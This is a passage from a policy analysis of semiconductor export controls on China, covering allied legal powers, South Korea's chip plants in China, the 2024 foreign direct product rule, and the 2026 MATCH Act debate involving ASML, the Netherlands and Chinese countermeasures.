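Allen and Goldston nevertheless conclude that legal powers alone do not explain why allied controls are weaker. Governments that wanted to act usually found a legal basis for doing so. The Dutch used an article of EU law that lets member states control unlisted goods for reasons of public security, and Japan used an act first passed in 1949. Germany added equipment for wafer inspection and dry etching to its national list in July 2024. Allied officials told CSIS that after Russia invaded Ukraine, they had used existing powers for restrictions they once thought would need new legislation.

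This is convincing for lists of machines but less so for the other controls. The study says allies have "most or all" of the powers they would need to tighten restrictions, but also recommends that they pass new laws if they cannot otherwise create their own foreign direct product rules. For services, it proposes that allies adopt BIS's broad reading of what counts as support for weapons of mass destruction, but it does not consider whether a Dutch or Japanese court would accept that reading.

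The study says effective controls need enforcement capacity and political will as well as legal authority. Two of its five recommendations concern capacity: the United States and its allies should spend more on licensing and enforcement, and punish violations more heavily, with personal fines or prison where appropriate. The American record supports both. BIS's licensing workload has roughly doubled since 2012, while its budget for the work has stayed almost flat after inflation. In November 2024, BIS fined the chipmaker GlobalFoundries $500,000 for shipments to a company on the Entity List, about 3 percent of the shipments' value. Even so, BIS's $222.4 million budget for 2024 was almost twice what Germany planned for its export control office in 2025.

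The remaining recommendations are for allied governments to stop their citizens from supporting advanced chip production in China, write restrictions that apply to the whole country, and develop equivalents of the foreign direct product rule.

The allies may not want to, and the study relies mostly on persuasion to change that. It quotes former American officials who said that allied governments do "not really understand" why Washington imposed its China-specific controls. But it also gives lost sales and Chinese retaliation as reasons for allied reluctance, and a better explanation would not remove either. None of the five recommendations offers allies compensation for them.

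### South Korea's position

South Korea was not party to the 2023 agreement, and it has a lot to lose in both chip exports to China and investments there. Roughly 60 percent of its chip exports, worth $66 billion, went to Chinese customers in 2022, though that includes chips for companies such as Apple that assemble products in China. In 2020 and 2021, SK hynix and Samsung invested more than $20 billion to buy or build plants in the Chinese cities of Dalian and Xi'an.

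The United States needs South Korea's cooperation because the country has about half the world's capacity to make DRAM, the kind of chip that manufacturers stack to make high-bandwidth memory. If SK hynix and Samsung could sell that memory freely to China, Chinese companies could build AI processors much more easily.

Until 2024, South Korean law was a bigger obstacle than Allen and Goldston's general conclusion suggests. The Foreign Trade Act let the trade ministry require licences only in line with the international control regimes, so it offered no clear basis for copying the Dutch or Japanese lists. On 21 August 2024, an amendment added "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation" as a basis for licences, which could cover a list agreed among a few countries. The wording suggests that Seoul still needs partners, so joining a group's controls would be easier than starting its own.

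By March 2025 South Korea had not used the new power to restrict advanced chip technology. The United States had already extended the foreign direct product rule to South Korean chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, after deciding that Seoul had no equivalent controls.

South Korea can be strict about technology exports when its own companies' lead is at stake. A separate law requires companies to get trade ministry approval before exporting any of 76 "national core technologies". According to the American chip industry's trade association, the government has often used this law to stop technology transfers to mainland China that would hurt Korean competitiveness, even when the transfers had no link to weapons. In September 2024, police arrested two former Samsung employees accused of trying to steal trade secrets for a Chinese chipmaker.

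South Korea therefore has experience of policing chip technology, but that enforcement protects Korean companies' business, whereas an embargo on memory chips would reduce their sales. The government accepted such losses when it joined international export controls on Russia in March 2022, after staying out of the 2014 sanctions over Crimea, but China is a far bigger customer than Russia was.

### The Korean plants in China

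Samsung makes NAND storage chips in Xi'an, and SK hynix makes NAND in Dalian and DRAM in Wuxi. These plants depend heavily on etching tools from American firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chip tools as hedge against US risks* (2026). Washington can therefore decide how the plants develop, regardless of South Korean law.

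The permissions have become less generous since 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first gave the companies one-year authorisations, and in 2023 it made the plants "validated end-users", which could receive certain controlled American equipment without individual licences. *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025), a rule BIS issued in September, ended that status from 31 December. The rule lists the Dalian plant under Intel's name, although Intel had agreed in 2020 to sell it to SK hynix for $9 billion.

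On 30 December Business Recorder (2025) reported that Washington had granted both companies a licence to bring in equipment during 2026. These annual licences limit quantities. They also exclude equipment for upgrading a plant's technology or expanding its capacity, according to Nam (2026) in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*. The companies now have to reapply each year, which lets Washington change the terms.

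In 2026 this policy conflicted with another American aim, attracting chip factories. Solidigm, SK hynix's American subsidiary, planned to spend about $45 billion on two NAND plants in Marcy, New York. SK hynix wanted to help pay for them by producing more at Dalian, which required more American tools. Solidigm executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times from late August, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). In late October Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler still said that the United States did not want to send more tools to China to upgrade or expand plants.

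SK hynix said it would only install equipment in an existing, empty cleanroom. The US government saw this as a possible expansion or upgrade, which seems fair, since AsiaOne's sources said the company needed to raise output in China and develop more sophisticated NAND production there.

Two people familiar with the matter said on 4 December that Solidigm had dropped the New York plan, according to Reuters' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). Washington had still not granted the Dalian licences. A spokesperson for New York's governor blamed the Trump administration, but one of the sources said a slowdown in the NAND market had also contributed. The research firm TrendForce expects NAND supply to exceed demand in 2027, so the project might have struggled even with the licences.

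Reuters' sources said in August 2026 that Samsung and SK hynix also feared future American rules could stop suppliers from servicing or replacing the Western tools already in their Chinese plants. As a hedge, the sources said, both had spent about two years testing etching tools from the Chinese toolmaker AMEC. The companies wanted the tools in reserve to maintain and upgrade existing lines, and had not decided whether to use them more widely.

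Samsung denied testing AMEC tools for its Chinese plant. SK hynix declined to comment in one version of the story. China Economic Review's *Samsung, SK Hynix test Chinese chips as hedge against US controls* (2026) preserved another version, in which SK hynix denied testing the tools for use in China.

If the sources are right, American policy is giving AMEC, a Chinese toolmaker, the chance to win approval from two of the world's best memory manufacturers. China's leading chipmakers already use AMEC's equipment, so the company does not depend on that chance. Deutsche Bank estimated that AMEC and three other Chinese toolmakers could together take 25 to 30 percent of China's $28 billion equipment market in 2026.

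Chen (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix reportedly seek China-free chip tool buffer against US controls*, reported that Samsung and SK hynix were also replacing some Chinese tools with Korean, American and other equipment, apparently as a hedge against US controls. The two reports are compatible if the companies want Chinese tools only as a fallback for their plants in China.

### How researchers reach allied governments

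Much of this work is reading other countries' laws. CSIS has published English translations of Dutch and Japanese equipment rules, and CSET has translated South Korea's law on industrial technology. Comparisons like Allen and Goldston's show American officials what they can realistically ask an ally to do.

In interviews with CSIS, German officials said that Germany's national controls apply to all countries in theory but effectively exempt EU members and other allies. Japanese officials said their trade ministry was planning a list of military end-users. The CSIS study does not name these officials, so readers cannot check what they said or judge whether they exaggerated how cooperative their governments are.

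Researchers also draw on the views of allied colleagues. Allen and Goldston thank the South Korean economist Wonho Yeon and the Taiwanese researcher Jeremy Chih-Cheng Chang for comments on drafts, along with government officials who wished to remain anonymous. In 2023 CSIS published *The Post-October 7 World*, in which authors from allied countries described the controls from their own countries' perspectives. Allen and Goldston cite it in their accounts of the Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan.

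Think tanks also host speeches by officials and unofficial dialogues, where officials and scholars can test ideas without committing their governments. Nishimura, then Japan's trade minister, spoke at CSIS in January 2023, about three weeks before the agreement in Washington. CSIS also holds an annual unofficial dialogue with the Korea Foundation, which is affiliated with South Korea's foreign ministry.

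People also move between government and policy research. Reinsch and Kevin Wolf, who both commented on Allen and Goldston's drafts, had earlier held senior export control posts in the Commerce Department. Khan moved from CSET to the staff of the White House National Security Council.

Allied countries have their own specialist institutes, often closer to government than American think tanks are. Japan set up the Center for Information on Security Trade Control after American intelligence discovered in 1987 that Toshiba Machine had sold the Soviet Union milling machines for submarine propellers. The Korea Trade Security Administration helps the South Korean government carry out its controls and, since 2024, has also helped it make policy. In Taiwan, the government-funded institute DSET reported in August 2024 that the Chinese company Bitmain was employing Taiwanese engineers remotely to design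 controlled AI chips. Allen and Goldston cited that finding as evidence of a gap in Taiwan's rules.

The clearest evidence of researchers' influence is in Washington, where the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence cited Khan's work and Khan later joined the government. In allied capitals, the documented pressure came from the American government. The first Trump administration reportedly showed Dutch leaders classified intelligence in 2019 to persuade them to restrict EUV machines. In an October 2020 memo, the Dutch defence ministry warned that further exports could increase the risk of NATO members facing advanced weapons, and noted an "emphatic appeal" from the United States. German officials said they extended their control list in 2024 to align with American controls. Allen and Goldston do not credit a think tank with any of these decisions, though researchers may still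 have shaped what American diplomats asked for.

That possibility gives allies a reason to be wary. Allen and Goldston measure every country against the American system, so they treat most differences as gaps to close, and they urge the Trump administration to ask allies "hard questions" about alignment. Their funder, RAND, does much of its research for the US government. Corporate funding can have the opposite influence. Reinsch and colleagues, whose paper American toolmakers helped fund, proposed concessions to allies that could allow those companies to sell more.

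Allen and Goldston depart from Washington's case in places. They raise concerns about the Justice Department's decision to disband a unit that prosecuted corporate export control violations, and they leave open whether poor American diplomacy caused the Dutch and Japanese delays. Readers can check their account of allied law against the published statutes.

Their study contains much less on who should bear the costs, which is the question South Korean writers have pressed. After the Dalian dispute became public, China's state-run Global Times urged Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure. In *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, Lee (2026) notes that Beijing has an interest in dividing Seoul from Washington, but still sees reason for concern that American policy has not adequately accounted for Korean companies' commercial interests.

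## From agreement to compulsion: December 2024 to December 2026

### The December 2024 rule and its exemptions

On 2 December 2024 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to foreign-made chipmaking machines. A listed machine bound for China now needs an American licence if it contains a chip made with American technology, however small a part that chip is. Almost every chip factory uses some American equipment, so the rule can cover nearly any modern machine. For a group of Chinese fabs on the Entity List, BIS wrote a version that covers many more kinds of machine.

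BIS then exempted exports from more than thirty countries, including the Netherlands, Japan and Germany, but not from South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia or Israel. A South Korean toolmaker therefore needs a US licence for some sales that a Japanese rival can make with only a Japanese one.

The exemption also encourages governments to adopt controls equivalent to America's, because they can then free their companies from American licensing and make the decisions themselves. Washington had offered the same incentive in February 2022, when it applied foreign direct product rules to Russia but exempted countries that promised similar restrictions. South Korea was not on the first list of exempt countries, but it announced its own controls within days, and BIS exempted it in early March.

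The offer of exemption has achieved less with chipmaking equipment. South Korea had still not used its new legal power by March 2025. In January 2025 the Dutch government announced licence requirements for more measuring and inspection equipment from 1 April, and Japan proposed controls on more than ten further chip-related items. Both countries were already exempt, so they did not tighten their rules to gain exemption, though they may have wanted to keep it. Exemption also required little, since the Dutch received it without any equivalent of the Entity List.

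### What the MATCH Act would require

The sponsors of the MATCH Act want to raise that price. Their bill exists in several versions. The original, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), was introduced on 2 April and would control any chipmaking machine or component that China does not make in high volume and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. This resembles Khan's old condition that governments should restrict only what China cannot make.

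The bill covers some equipment by name: immersion lithography machines, cobalt deposition tools, cryogenic etching tools, and the deposition and etching tools that make through-silicon vias, the vertical connections between the layers of high-bandwidth memory. It covers immersion machines "regardless of overlay", so even ASML's least accurate immersion models would lose the exemption that the Dutch rules give machines with an overlay worse than 2.40 nm.

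The bill is stricter about particular factories, which it would bar from receiving anything that Washington can bring under its jurisdiction, whether or not the item is on a control list. They include Chinese-owned plants that make advanced chips and all plants belonging to SMIC, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC, Huawei, the chipmaker Hua Hong or any Chinese toolmaker. The bill would give Washington a power over individual customers that Dutch and Japanese law mostly does not provide. It would also cut Chinese toolmakers off from foreign parts.

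Servicing means almost any help with a machine, including installation, repair, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting.

American diplomats would start asking allies to match these controls as soon as the bill became law. Within 60 days, officials would list the machines and factories covered. By day 150, they would have to certify that every allied country that makes such equipment had matched the controls, or name those that had not. The Commerce Department, working with the State Department, would then have to apply American controls to machines from the named countries, prohibit exports to the listed factories and refuse licences for servicing there.

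It could do this by claiming jurisdiction over the machines themselves or by restricting the American components inside them. The second method can be physically enforced, because ASML's subsidiary Cymer makes light sources in San Diego. If an ally later adopted matching controls, officials could lift the American ones.

The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) followed on 13 April. Representative Michael Baumgartner, the House sponsor, then offered a less strict version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026).

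| | House bill | Senate bill | House substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| One possible extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Exports to listed factories | Denial | Denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing at listed factories | Denial | Denial | Licence required |
| When American controls follow | Any ally falls short | Officials certify that diplomacy with that ally has failed | Any ally falls short |

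Japan and the Netherlands each took more than 150 days to put rules into force after agreeing to them in January 2023. The extension would give them about enough time, but only if they were already taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards matching controls.

The Senate text describes a diplomatic agreement as "the best and most sustainable path to alignment" and directs officials to assess positive incentives, but provides no money for them. It applies American controls to an ally's machines only after officials certify that further delay would materially undermine national security. An administration that wanted to avoid a confrontation could decline to certify this, and the text does not specify what would happen then. The House versions do not require this certification.

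All three versions exempt existing factories in China that a foreign company still owns. This gives Samsung's plant in Xi'an and SK hynix's plants only limited protection. New plants would get no exemption, and the exclusion from the countrywide controls mentions "exports" but not servicing, though the controls cover both.

Both original bills also cover factories whose owner has a joint development or collaboration agreement with a Chinese toolmaker. Read literally, that clause could cover Samsung's or SK hynix's factories if the companies' reported tests of AMEC's tools involved such an agreement. Baumgartner's substitute dropped the clause. Under all the versions, BIS could still limit the Korean plants through the annual licences it already issues.

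South Korea could count as an allied supplier, since the definition includes any friendly country that makes covered equipment. Its toolmakers could lose Chinese customers, but restrictions on CXMT and YMTC would hold back two competitors of Samsung and SK hynix.

### Into the defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. By 15 July it was in a package of amendments to the Senate's version, according to a newsletter on Senator Jim Banks's website (2026). The House passed its own version that month by 216 votes to 212 while the Senate's was stalled, as Breaking Defense reported in *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains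 stalled in the Senate* (2026).

Until November, the MATCH Act looked unlikely to pass, according to Reiners's *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (2026). Then a scandal over Nvidia chips smuggled to China weakened the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had been an influential opponent of tighter controls in Washington. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed a group of chip bills for the defence package, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

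Scott's approval was the last the sponsors needed, and House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the MATCH Act in the defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The act was not yet law on 7 December, when *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (IANS, 2026) reported that Banks was urging the Senate to pass the bill without delay. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was making an urgent trip to Washington to stop the act, according to *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (The Hague Insider, 2026).

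Negotiators had reportedly softened the servicing rules by then. Faisal wrote that the defence bill version kept the 150 days but would let companies such as ASML service restricted tools in China with American permission, whereas the original bills called for denying it. Baumgartner's substitute had made a similar change in April.

How much this helps ASML depends on how often officials approve servicing applications. The substitute requires an annual certification that officials review them under "the same standard" as exports, which is a presumption of denial. If that wording survives, the concession is small. BIS had approved none of the ASML repair-related applications that the House Select Committee reviewed. A more lenient administration could grant licences freely, so ASML would depend on who held the White House. Reiners expects Trump to have leeway over the toughest provisions.

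### The sponsors' case and the replies

The Senate sponsors say in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer And Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* that they want to stop adversaries buying chokepoint equipment "from the United States or our partners that they cannot build themselves". FDD Action, which supports the bill, argues in *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) that it "closes the allied gap".

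Chinese manufacturers bought more than $13 billion of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, and more than 300 are thought to be running in Chinese fabs, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Huawei's Ascend AI chips are made on this older equipment using multiple patterning.

These figures support the restrictions on servicing more clearly than those on sales. A sales ban would stop China adding machines but leave the installed ones working. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in April that China could not make its own chips without the restricted tools and probably wouldn't be able to for years. China already has hundreds of those tools, so he overstated what a sales ban could do. Without ASML's engineers, parts and software, the installed machines would probably become less reliable, though nobody has published a good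 estimate of how quickly.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that limiting sales would only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). Other critics made a similar case against limits on servicing, arguing that Chinese chipmakers could take apart and copy the scanners they already own.

Representative John Moolenaar, a House sponsor, told the Financieele Dagblad that Beijing would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out of the market anyway. Dassen and Moolenaar may both be right, since a ban could speed up work that China would have done without one. ASML has an interest in continued sales, but its warning is more convincing when applied to servicing, because a chipmaker with 300 idle or ageing machines would have good reason to learn how to repair them.

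The Dutch government's main objection is that each country should set its own export rules. Its foreign ministry told Politico that "extraterritorial measures run counter to this principle and are unacceptable between partners". Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" in late November and planned to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami, according to Faisal (2026) in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*.

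The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, took the same position on 30 November, saying, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed." National trade ministers also complained publicly, according to *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). Japan's Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon would face the same pressure to comply.

American inconsistency makes it harder to win foreign support for the MATCH Act. Dutch critics have pointed out that Washington let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds. The defence package would partly answer that complaint, because it also includes a bill that would ban sales of Nvidia's best chips to China for at least 18 months. The ban would give Washington what Khan calls "skin in the game", though a temporary ban is a much smaller sacrifice for Washington than five years of restrictions would be for ASML.

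### What ASML could lose

China's share of ASML's revenue has kept falling, from nearly a third in 2025 to an expected 20 percent or so in 2026. Estimates of what the MATCH Act would cost vary widely, depending on whether they cover only servicing in China or all of ASML's Chinese business. IO+ puts servicing revenue at $1 billion to $1.5 billion and the value of the whole business at up to $9 billion.

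The higher figure is too pessimistic as a forecast, since existing foreign-owned plants in China could remain customers. JPMorgan estimates, according to 葉, that the proposed controls could reduce ASML's projected 2028 revenue by 10 percent, about half of China's expected share in 2026. That would be a serious loss, but ASML could survive it.

### China's threats and countermeasures

China could make compliance much more expensive. On 7 April, five days after Baumgartner introduced the House bill, China's State Council issued regulations against foreign laws it considers unlawfully extraterritorial, according to the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The regulations allow countermeasures against actions that harm China's sovereignty, security or development. IO+ reported that, under decrees adopted this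 year, foreign companies also face heavy penalties if they break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

ASML has contracts to service machines in China. If Washington refused it a servicing licence, the company would have to break either American or Chinese law. This danger is more specific than Beijing's general protests. In July, for example, Beijing denounced the plan to put the chip measures in the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

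China could also retaliate against the Netherlands as a whole. When Beijing restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American trade actions, it affected European companies too. Reiners thinks China would not hesitate to make an example of the Netherlands to discourage others from siding with Washington. This is plausible, especially after the gallium and germanium controls of 2023, but the rare earths dispute was with the United States and covered more than chips. It shows that Beijing can hurt Europe by restricting exports, but it is weaker evidence of when Beijing would do so to punish the Dutch.

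Two other disputes are easy to confuse with this one. When the Chinese foreign ministry promised in November to do "what is necessary", it was responding to an American rule on remote access to advanced chips. China's trade measures against Japan since November 2025 followed Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan, so they don't show what chip controls cost Japan.

Compulsion might protect allied governments a little. In Beijing on 25 November, the Dutch foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said that the Netherlands must make its own export control decisions. If the United States then imposed the controls, the Dutch government could tell China that it had opposed them. That argument would help ASML less, because China's penalties apply to companies that comply with the controls.

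### A small regime or a threat

The main alternative is the small forum of chip-producing democracies that Khan proposed in 2021. It would resemble the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which Western governments restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. Its members decided by consensus, and it closed in 1994.

A modern version could include the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and Russia would have no veto. Its members would write the control list together, and each would enforce it through its own officials, who know the country's companies and can inspect them. BIS has to rely much more on what a foreign company tells it, or on threatening to withhold American parts.

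But the members of a small forum could still disagree. Only three governments were behind the 2023 agreement, and their later talks reportedly broke down over memory and older logic chips. Any member of a new regime could block a control in the same way. The MATCH Act overrides such disagreements, which is why its sponsors like it and allies object.

The threat of compulsion probably helped persuade South Korea to restrict exports to Russia in 2022, since Seoul acted quickly once its exporters faced American licensing. The Dutch also stopped the EUV sale to China in 2019 under heavy American pressure. In both cases Washington asked for something limited, and the ally was willing to accept the consequences of complying. South Korea also had its own reasons to oppose the invasion of Ukraine.

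The MATCH Act would require more. Within 150 days, the Netherlands would have to give up most sales of immersion machines to China, restrict servicing and create controls on individual customers that its law does not now allow. European governments also do not share Washington's interest in holding back Chinese AI, as Reiners points out, and may benefit from Chinese competition with American AI companies. A threat cannot change those interests, and it could strengthen European politicians who want less cooperation with the United States.

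It also makes earlier American promises less reliable. The Netherlands and Japan got their exemptions in December 2024 after adopting controls of their own. Baumgartner's substitute lists "removing existing license exemptions" among the methods Commerce could use against allied countries. A government that expects Washington to demand more after each concession has less reason to make another.

Delay also gives Chinese buyers time to stockpile, because the bill gives them advance notice of the restrictions. At the recent rate of about $6 billion a year, they would buy roughly $2.5 billion of DUV machines in 150 days, and they would have a strong incentive to buy faster. All three texts mention the risk of stockpiling, but they require officials to report steps against it only if those officials extend the deadline.

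The threat would be most useful if the administration offered allies a narrower deal before the deadline. It has some room to do so because, according to 葉, the White House has told European officials that the bill is Congress's initiative. It could ask the Dutch to control the remaining immersion machines and servicing at the most advanced Chinese fabs, and in return offer secure exemptions and help against Chinese retaliation. But only controls with "the same practical effect" as America's would qualify under the House texts as written, so Congress would have to let the administration settle for less.
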